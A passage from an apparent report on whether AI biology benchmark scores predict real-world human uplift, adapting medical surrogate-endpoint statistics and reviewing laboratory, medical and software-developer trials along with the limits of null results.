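In 1992 Freedman and colleagues suggested replacing the pass-or-fail test with an estimate of how much of the treatment's effect runs through the marker. The formula is

PE = 1 − β_S / β,

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker. If a drug prevents 4 deaths per 100 patients overall, and 1 per 100 among patients with the same marker value, the proportion explained is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. A perfect surrogate would score 100%.

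The name "proportion explained" is misleading because the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. For the drug with the direct harm, the total effect is 3.6 extra deaths per 100 patients and the adjusted effect is 5, so the proportion explained is 1 − 5/3.6, or −39%. In the two ovarian cancer trials, Buyse and colleagues calculated 134%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%, because the treatment's effect on survival changed direction after the adjustment. In a trial of interferon for an eye disease, the estimate was 61%, with an interval from −19% to 141%, which is compatible with either a useless marker or a perfect one.

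These intervals are wide mainly because β is in the denominator. When a treatment has little effect on the outcome, a small change in β changes the ratio a lot. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that the proportion is undefined when the effect is zero. Molenberghs and colleagues found that the ratio also depends partly on how much the marker varies between patients compared with the outcome, which has no bearing on how good the marker is. They construct a case in which the marker and the treatment together predict each patient's outcome exactly, yet the proportion explained can take any positive value.

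The AI version needs a marker for each participant as well as a score for each model. Testers could give everyone a written quiz on the protocol, and people in the model group would answer it with the model's help. If the model raised laboratory success by 8 percentage points overall but by 6 points among people with the same quiz result, the quiz would account for 1 − 6/8, or 25%, of the uplift. Testers could use this to estimate how much written knowledge contributes, but only in a trial that found clear uplift.

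### Trial-level association and the surrogate threshold effect

A single trial cannot show whether the link between marker and outcome holds for other treatments. In their 2000 paper, Buyse and colleagues therefore treated each trial as one data point. For trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the marker, α_i, and its effect on the outcome, β_i. In its simplest form, the method then fits a line through these pairs:

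β_i = θ₀ + θ₁α_i + e_i,

where e_i is the distance of trial i from the line. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for, or

R² = 1 − Var(e_i) / Var(β_i).

An R² of 1 would mean that the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it. The fuller version of the model also uses the marker's average level in each trial's control group.

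This method suits an adjudicator better than the older ones because it indicates what to expect from the next treatment. It can also use null trials. It doesn't require knowing the mechanism, since a drug with an unsuspected direct harm shows up as a point far from the line.

The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the marker that predicts a non-zero effect on the outcome. To find it, researchers draw 95% prediction limits around the line and find where the limit nearer to "no benefit" crosses zero. In their colorectal cancer study, Buyse and colleagues applied this method to 10 trials in early disease, with 10,255 patients, and 10 trials in advanced disease, with 3,089. The marker was disease-free survival (the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies) in early disease and progression-free survival (the time until the cancer advances or the patient dies) in advanced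 disease.

The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93 in early disease and 0.86 in advanced disease. A new drug for advanced colorectal cancer would therefore have to cut the risk of progression or death by at least 14% before anyone could predict that it extends life. Since a trial only estimates the hazard ratio, its whole confidence interval should lie below 0.86.

One trial, which had only 150 patients but reported extreme benefits on both measures, strongly influenced the result for advanced disease. Without it, the correlation between effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74, and the threshold moved from 0.86 to 0.77. Buyse and colleagues found no defect in the trial that would justify leaving it out. They also fitted a line by a robust method, which is less sensitive to outliers. For a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression, the ordinary line predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.86 for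 death, while the robust line predicts about 0.94, which is less than half the benefit.

The method also needs trials in which treatments differ in how well they work. In two earlier colorectal trials, interferon had no overall effect on progression or survival, and its effects on the two correlated very poorly across hospitals. A set of uplift trials that were all null would have the same problem, because there would be hardly any variation in uplift for the scores to predict.

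### How cancer markers have scored

Cancer researchers have used these tests more than most other researchers because survival takes long to measure. DeMets and colleagues report an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. The correlations were much weaker than in the colorectal study.

| Marker | Treatments | Correlation with effect on survival (95% confidence interval) |
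|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | Chemotherapy, early colorectal cancer | 0.94 (0.87 to 1.01) |
| Progression-free survival | Chemotherapy, advanced colorectal cancer | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) |
| Progression-free survival, without the influential trial | Chemotherapy, advanced colorectal cancer | 0.74 (0.44 to 1.04) |
| Progression-free survival | Checkpoint inhibitors, advanced solid cancers | 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81) |
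| Tumour response (shrinkage) | Checkpoint inhibitors, advanced solid cancers | 0.57 (0.23 to 0.89) |

(A correlation cannot exceed 1, and the upper limits above 1 come from the approximation behind the intervals.)

Progression-free survival looks like an excellent marker for one group of drugs and a poor one for another. DeMets and colleagues think that checkpoint inhibitors have long-term effects on survival that progression-free survival does not capture. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts uplift well for models that only answer questions might predict it badly for models that plan a project and check the user's work.

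Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, found only one national agency with a numerical cut-off for the strength of the association. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care gives its top rating when the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. Both colorectal markers meet this cut-off when all the trials are included, but in advanced disease the lower end drops to 0.44 without the influential trial.

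Most markers behind cancer approvals have much less support. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 FDA approvals of cancer drugs on surrogate endpoints between 1992 and 2019. It found a high correlation with mortality (0.85 or more) for 5% of them, a medium one for 2%, a poor one (0.7 or less) for 16%, and results that varied between studies for 17%. For the other 61%, it found no documented correlation. Some of those markers may still be good, since a missing study is different from a bad result. But *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a review of 15 completed validation studies by the FDA in cancer, of which only one showed a strong correlation with overall survival.

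Regulators' use of a marker is therefore a poor guide to how well it has performed in tests. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *From Survival to Significance*, the summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, contrasts progression-free survival with the rate at which kidney function declines. Treatments' effects on kidney decline are very strongly associated with their effects on kidney failure, but the FDA has accepted that marker only in some studies and settings. Progression-free survival is widely used despite its weaker record.

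Treatment effects also tend to look larger in trials that use surrogate endpoints. In a comparison of 185 randomised trials that Weir and Taylor describe, effects in these trials were 28% to 48% larger on average than in trials that used outcomes that matter to patients. An adjudicator who assumes that a jump in benchmark score means an equally large jump in danger could overestimate the danger in the same way.

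### A regression with five models

In an AI version of the trial-level method, each model or model generation takes the place of a drug trial. The marker effect is the change in benchmark score from an older reference model, and the outcome effect is the change in measured uplift. If uplift is the success rate of people with a model minus that of people with the internet alone, the change in uplift is the success rate with the new model minus the rate with the reference model.

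Suppose testers have run trials on five models, with these invented results:

| Model | Gain in benchmark score (points) | Gain in uplift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 9 |
| D | 40 | 8 |
| E | 50 | 12 |

The best-fitting line is

gain in uplift = −0.2 + 0.24 × gain in score,

and R² is 0.90, which looks like a strong result. But five points pin it down very loosely. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for R² runs from about 0.17 to 0.99. Simulations in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* show the same difficulty. With five trials of 60 patients and a true R² of 0.90, the typical interval ran from 0.40 to 0.998, and enlarging each trial to 300 patients only raised the lower end to 0.50.

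Now a sixth model arrives with a gain of 40 points. The line predicts a gain in uplift of 9.4 points, and the 95% prediction interval is

9.4 ± 3.18 × 1.46 × √(1 + 1/5 + (40 − 30)²/1000) = 9.4 ± 5.3.

Here 1.46 is the typical distance of the five models from the line. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because estimating the line's slope and intercept from five data points leaves only three degrees of freedom. Under the square root, 30 is the average gain in score and 1,000 is the sum of the squared distances from that average. The interval runs from 4.1 to 14.7 points, so the real gain could be less than half the predicted gain or more than one and a half times it.

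The surrogate threshold effect is a score gain of about 23 points, beyond which the whole interval lies above zero. A capability threshold will usually require more than a non-zero gain in uplift, though. Suppose the threshold is a 10-point increase in uplift. The whole interval would fall below 10 only for score gains under about 20 points, and above 10 only for score gains over about 80. For gains in between, which include those of three of the five models already tested, the benchmark can't establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the reference model scored 30%, no later model could gain more than 70 points, so this benchmark could never be used to show that a model had crossed it.

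Real data would probably be noisier. If success rates were 10% with the reference model and 20% with the new one, with 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 5 points, more than three times the scatter in the table. Reducing that standard error to 1.5 points would take about 1,100 people in each group. Adding models would also help, but only up to a point. With twenty models spread over the same range and the same scatter, the margin of error on the prediction would shrink from 5.3 points to about 3.2.

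### What would validate a benchmark

Weir and Taylor describe three levels of evidence for surrogates. The lowest is biological plausibility, the next is a correlation between marker and outcome, and the highest is randomised trials in which treatments changed both. A biology benchmark would need a purpose-built study to reach the highest level.

Such a study would include at least ten models, and preferably twenty, with scores from low to high. Including old models would widen the range. Some of the models should have similar scores but come from different developers or behave differently, to test whether models with similar scores provide similar uplift. Testers would randomly assign novices to one of the models or to the internet alone, and give everyone the same harmless task, equipment and time limit. They would score each model with the same tools and settings that participants get.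 Otherwise a mismatch between score and uplift might only reflect better elicitation in one of the two tests.

The number of participants needed is a serious obstacle. Comparing ten models with an internet-only group, with 100 people in each group, would take 1,100 novices, about seven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Medical researchers can partly make up for a shortage of trials by dividing the ones they have. Buyse and colleagues had ovarian cancer data from only four trials, too few for the method, so they used individual hospitals in the two larger trials as separate data points. Dividing uplift trials by laboratory wouldn't work the same way, because a model has the same benchmark score in every laboratory. Testers could instead split the benchmark by topic and the laboratory work by task, and check whether gains on cell-culture questions predict gains in culturing cells.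 That would give several data points per model, though they would not be fully independent, because the same people would perform several tasks.

Testers could also save money by checking the cheaper assumptions first. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) divide the assumptions behind a benchmark into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as whether real users write questions as complete as the benchmark's, and researchers can test them by collecting conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what people do afterwards, such as whether they follow the advice, and testing them requires a behavioural experiment. In the one medical trial they analysed, each type accounted for about half of the gap between the models' scores and the users' results. They warn that these proportions may not apply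 elsewhere. If the proportions were similar for laboratory work, a benchmark with more realistic conversations would still leave a large part of the gap.

The most convincing check would be to predict the results of new uplift trials from benchmark scores. Before each trial, the testers would publish the range of uplift that the model's score implies and how accurate their predictions must be to pass. If about 95% of the results fell inside the 95% ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to lie on one side of the capability threshold, an adjudicator could reasonably rule on similar models from their scores alone. A new type of model would need new trials, as checkpoint inhibitors did after chemotherapy.

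## How AI benchmark scores compare with trials on people

The evidence so far is much thinner than a purpose-built study would provide. It comes from separate trials in biology, medicine and software, which used different models and set people different tasks. Most of these trials can be compared with some measure of how the same models perform alone, so an adjudicator can at least see how far apart the two results are and look for the reasons.

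### A virology score and a laboratory trial

The best-known biology result is that o3 outscored 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. That figure is o3's rank among the experts, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The experts were given questions from their own specialties, as one of the laboratory trial's authors notes in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They still averaged 22%, according to Zhang and colleagues, partly because the test gave no credit for incomplete answers. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up but not ask a colleague, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and help.

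The laboratory trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The model group could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, for about the last two weeks, GPT-5. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain a weak result.

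All participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The middle three are the core steps in building a virus, and the trial used a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they worked without human guidance. They were trained only in laboratory safety and in using AI models. Both groups took the four-hour AI course before randomisation.

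Hong and colleagues took unusual care to avoid bias. They registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who scored a sample could not tell whether the person who made it had used a model. Firewalls were meant to keep the internet group away from AI tools. Four people in that group admitted to occasional use, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The investigators lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, but this seems harmless because it happened before unblinding, when they could not have known which group it would favour.

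| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group did so, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With only nine successes, the trial had little statistical power. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

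The models' most favourable result was in cell culture. The risk ratio was 1.25 (P = 0.059), and people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (P = 0.025). This comparison deserves less weight because it selects people by what they did after randomisation. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the models' favour, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models improved performance at cell culture, which is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than their wording suggests.

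They also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, adjusting for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold. If the analysis's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). For the three core tasks together, the analysis gives a ratio of 1.32, compared with 0.79 in the raw results. The estimate is above 1 because the good result in cell culture raises the analysis's estimates for the other tasks.

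Such borrowing makes sense if a model that helps with one task tends to help with the others. The participants' chat logs give some reason to doubt this. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

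Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps. The completion rate was higher in the model group than in the control group for 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's public summary counts 17 steps, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons, because the same people attempted every step and had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. In an analysis that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models probably helped novices start and get further, but it is much less clear whether they helped anyone finish.

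People with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models lost confidence in how much the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

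Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, so the scores may exaggerate what a novice can get from a model. Or the participants may have been poor at getting useful answers from the models, so the trial would understate what a more practised user could achieve. Heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether to discount the benchmark score or the trial.

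### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed at the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had assumed even higher rates when they calculated how many participants they needed.

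| | Internet alone | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters overestimated both how easy the tasks were for novices and how much the models would help. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But the ratio between their two medians is closer to the pooled estimate of 1.42 than any other group's in the table. This is only suggestive, since a ratio of two medians need not match what any individual virologist believed, and the groups are so small that chance could explain the differences between them.

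An adjudicator who has a benchmark score but no trial must likewise guess how many novices will succeed with the model. The forecasts show that well-informed people can be wrong about this by a factor of five, even if they know virology.

After they learned the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is a very large correction to base on nine successes. The forecasters also assumed slow progress in the laboratory, although Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

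### Novices at a computer and novices at the bench

Zhang and colleagues tested novices at a computer, with models of about the same generation. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, above the experts' 22%. Across all the tasks, novices' odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high.

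The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, novices with models scored 25% and experts scored 33%. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the models alone scored 61% and novices with models scored 42%. Novices with models therefore scored about a third to a half lower than the models alone, even on tests that involved no lab work. Part of the reason seems to be that novices trusted their own judgement when they should have trusted the model's, because those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. However, novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 28% while the best model alone scored 21%.

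The uplift disappeared in one task, a virology design problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave both groups a published paper containing the key method. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Models may add little for someone who already has the right document, which would make uplift depend heavily on what the comparison group can find. However, the result is hard to interpret because some models refused to answer and the testers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

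The strength of this study's evidence also varies by task. The ten people who alternated between conditions, all from subjects such as English and philosophy, took the written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds did the long coding and design tasks, usually one each. The increase on the virology test is too large to dismiss, but a sample of ten is too small to show much about how the increase would vary among novices in general.

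A small pilot provides only weak evidence of a similar increase in laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States asked ten colleagues without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

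Everyone who failed could try again, but the paper reports the second attempts inconsistently. It describes one further success in the internet group, which would make two out of five, but gives the total as three. The caption of the results figure, which the commentary *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) reproduces, puts the model group one person ahead, which agrees with four successes against three. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone.

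The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most people could complete it without a model. Active Site's core tasks were too hard, since hardly anyone could complete them at all. A trial can miss real uplift in either case. Nobody knew how hard the tasks would be for novices until novices tried them.

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers saw during it. In early runs they used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away when they switched to o1. A written biology test would not have revealed it, because the error did not come from a lack of biological knowledge.

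Neither laboratory trial included a model released after August 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence for uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed. It also notes that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make the model more capable. A score or trial that leaves out such software may therefore underestimate what people can do with a model.

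### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in medicine, that shows where people lose the benefit of a model's help. The trial recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Each person read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, named conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

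When the researchers gave the same descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone were right about what to do in 56.3% of cases. Their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group.

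Raman and colleagues trace the fall from 95% to 34% in stages. Accuracy fell to 83% when they replaced the doctors' full descriptions with messages patients had written, then to 64% when they also let the conversation run over several messages. The rest of the fall came from people leaving the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers.

The transcripts help to explain both kinds of loss. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out important symptoms, and the user mentioned more of them later in only seven of those. The models' replies were also inconsistent. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions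 that users then put in their answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted the users' results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how the users did. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the human participants with another AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people, and the scenarios in which they did well did not predict where real people did well. A developer who simulates novices to save the cost of an uplift trial could likewise misjudge how much a biology model helps real ones.

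Zhang and colleagues also tested people at a computer but found large uplift, whereas Bean and colleagues found none. Several differences could explain this. Novices could rarely answer the biology questions with the internet alone, while the medical descriptions concerned common conditions that a search engine handles fairly well. The biology participants also had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could compare several newer models, while the medical participants each earned £2.25 and had one older model. Someone planning an attack would probably be more like the biology participants in time and motivation, which is a reason not to take the medical result as reassurance about weapons.

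Studies of professionals have found similar results. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and worse than the system alone. Raman and colleagues describe another in which health workers preferred their notes after a model had helped with them but were no better at deciding which patients to test.

### Experienced software developers

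Novices may fail to benefit from a model because they cannot recognise its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested people who should have no such difficulty. METR recruited 16 developers who had each worked on one large software project, for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

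The developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Economists and machine learning researchers predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Even after the study, the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, so an adjudicator should be careful with users' own reports of how much a model helped them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warn against applying the result to other settings, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had very high standards for new code. Earlier experiments with artificial exercises had found large gains, including a 56% speedup in building a simple web server. A short, self-contained exercise like that resembles a benchmark question much more than it resembles work on a million lines of code.

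The forecasters seem to have expected more than the benchmark evidence at the time supported. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete alone half the time. The blogger Dubach cites METR's figure of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average, so that score gave no reason to expect the model to complete most of them alone, though it could still have helped with parts of the work.

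METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first study (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a 6% speedup for the whole sample and 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

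None of these figures is a good guide to the true effect. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls its own data "an unreliable signal" because the experiment no longer captured a fair sample of developers and tasks. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, or withhold the tasks on which it helps most, the trial misses those cases and underestimates the effect. METR thinks that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it describes the data as "only very weak evidence" for how much faster, in a passage quoted in the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

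Biology trials could face the same problem. Once students are used to working with AI every day, researchers may struggle to recruit novices who will spend eight weeks in a laboratory without it, and those who agree may not be typical.

### The pairs side by side

An adjudicator could fit a regression line to the results for the five invented models but not to these, because each trial has its own benchmark and measure of success, and the comparison groups range from philosophy graduates to professional programmers. Only Bean and colleagues compared several models on the same task, and their three models scored too similarly to show whether a better model helps people more.

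Money only partly explains why there are so few pairs of benchmarks and trials. According to METR's post about the Active Site trial, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Skilled staff were scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. Developers also released four new frontier models while it was running, so the models it tested were already from an earlier generation before anyone had analysed the data.

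| Models | Score without users | Trial | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and others, mid-2025 | o3 above 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test | Hong and colleagues: 153 novices in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without; not significant |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others, mid-2025 | 49% on a molecular biology test, 61% on LAB-Bench | Zhang and colleagues: 57 novices at a computer | Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%; significant |
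| o1, late 2024 | None matched to the task | *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*: 10 novices | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with the model, 1 of 5 without; too small to judge |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, 2024 | 94.9% of cases with a relevant condition named | Bean and colleagues: 1,298 members of the public | Under 34.5% with models; significantly worse than the control group |
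| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Time horizon of 60 minutes (3.7 Sonnet) | Becker and colleagues: 16 developers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| Various coding tools, from August 2025 | None matched to the tools used | METR: returning and new developers | Time cut by 18% and 4% respectively; neither significant, and the sample was biased |

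## What a null uplift trial rules out

A developer who argues that its model is safe will probably cite Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the largest of its kind. Four of 77 novices with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 who had only the internet. Before relying on that result, an adjudicator has to work out how large an effect the trial could have missed, and whether its conditions match the ruling at hand. These questions apply to any null trial:

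1. Power: how likely was the trial to detect an effect that matters, given how many people actually succeeded?
2. Interval: what is the largest effect that still fits the data?
3. Participants: do they resemble the people the threshold is about?
4. Elicitation: did they get as much out of the models as a determined user would?
5. Control group: what help did it have, and did anyone in it use AI anyway?
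6. Endpoint: does success in the trial take the same things as success at the real task?
7. Duration: did people have enough time to succeed?
8. Models: are the tested models the ones in dispute?

### Power and the interval

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power. They based these estimates on the three core tasks, assuming that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual rate for cell culture was close, at 55%, but the rates for molecular cloning and virus production were much lower, at 18% and 12%.

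With so few successes, the trial had much less power than planned. Hong and colleagues estimate about 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Given the internet group's 6.6% success rate, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% with models. The trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of about 2.9, and the low success rates alone cut that chance to a little over 70%.

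Statisticians rightly distrust power calculations that use the effect a trial found, because these only restate the P value. Hong and colleagues avoided this by taking only the internet group's success rate from the results. That rate is uncertain, since five successes out of 76 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

The published power figures are also somewhat too high. Hong and colleagues had registered a test that relies on large numbers of successes, but before unblinding they replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which is valid for small numbers but very conservative. Its nominal false positive rate is 5%, but at these success rates the true rate is about 2%. Being this conservative also lowers the test's power, which an exact calculation puts at about 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3.

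The confidence interval for the risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut a novice's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubled them. The model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

The planned increase of 21.6 points is far outside the interval for the difference, but the planned ratio of 2.15 is inside the interval for the ratio, so the trial excluded the effect it was designed to find only on the absolute scale. When hardly anyone succeeds, even doubling the success rate adds only a few points. An adjudicator who wants to know how many more people like the participants could succeed should use the difference. For more skilled people, who would succeed more often without help, the ratio is probably a better guide, though nobody has tested whether it stays the same across skill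 levels.

### From a null result to a probability

Suppose that before the trial an adjudicator thought an odds ratio of 2 exactly as likely as no effect. If the odds ratio was 2, the trial had a 64% chance of missing it. If there was no effect, it had a 95% chance of a non-significant result. After hearing only that the result was not significant, the adjudicator should put the probability of an odds ratio of 2 at

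0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

The same calculation for an odds ratio of 3 gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.95), or about 22%. With the exact test's true error rate and power, the two probabilities rise to about 44% and 30%.

An adjudicator who knows the counts can make a better estimate by comparing how probable those counts are under each hypothesis. The odds ratio alone doesn't determine that probability, because it doesn't specify the success rates. A common solution, called profile likelihood, is to give each hypothesis the success rates that fit the data best. With no effect, the best fit is 5.9% in both groups. With an odds ratio of 2, it is 4.0% without models and 7.7% with them, and the actual counts are then 0.42 times as probable as under no effect. An adjudicator who started with even odds between these two hypotheses would now give the odds ratio of 2 a probability of 0.42 / 1.42, or about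 30%. For an odds ratio of 3, the counts are 0.16 times as probable as under no effect, and the same calculation gives about 14%.

| Evidence used | Odds ratio of 2 | Odds ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Not significant", with the published power and a 5% error rate | 40% | 22% |
| "Not significant", with the exact test's power and error rate | 44% | 30% |
| The counts, 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 | 30% | 14% |

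The counts are more reassuring than the bare finding of "not significant", which covers many results, including some that would suggest uplift. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Twelve would still have been a null result, even though those counts are about four and a half times as probable with an odds ratio of 2 as with no effect. The model group actually did slightly worse than the internet group, which is stronger evidence against a large effect than the average null result.

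Each percentage in the table compares one effect with no effect, so the percentages can't be added together. An adjudicator who began by considering all three possibilities equally likely would end at about 63% for no effect, 27% for an odds ratio of 2 and 10% for an odds ratio of 3. One who began 80% sure of an odds ratio of 2 because of the virology scores would still be 63% sure after seeing the counts. That adjudicator has already used the scores to set the starting point and should not count them again as separate evidence that the trial is wrong.

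These calculations use only the nine people who completed all the core tasks. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a 78% probability that models help at least a little with the core tasks together, and about 86% for a typical task of this kind. These probabilities include small uplift, so they are consistent with a doubling being unlikely.

### Why a claim of safety needs a margin

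An ordinary significance test assumes no effect until the data show otherwise. This is sensible when the claim is that a drug works, but it gives someone claiming that a model is safe a reason to run a small trial, since that is the easiest way to get a null result. Developers will probably pay for many uplift trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund Active Site's trial, though Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

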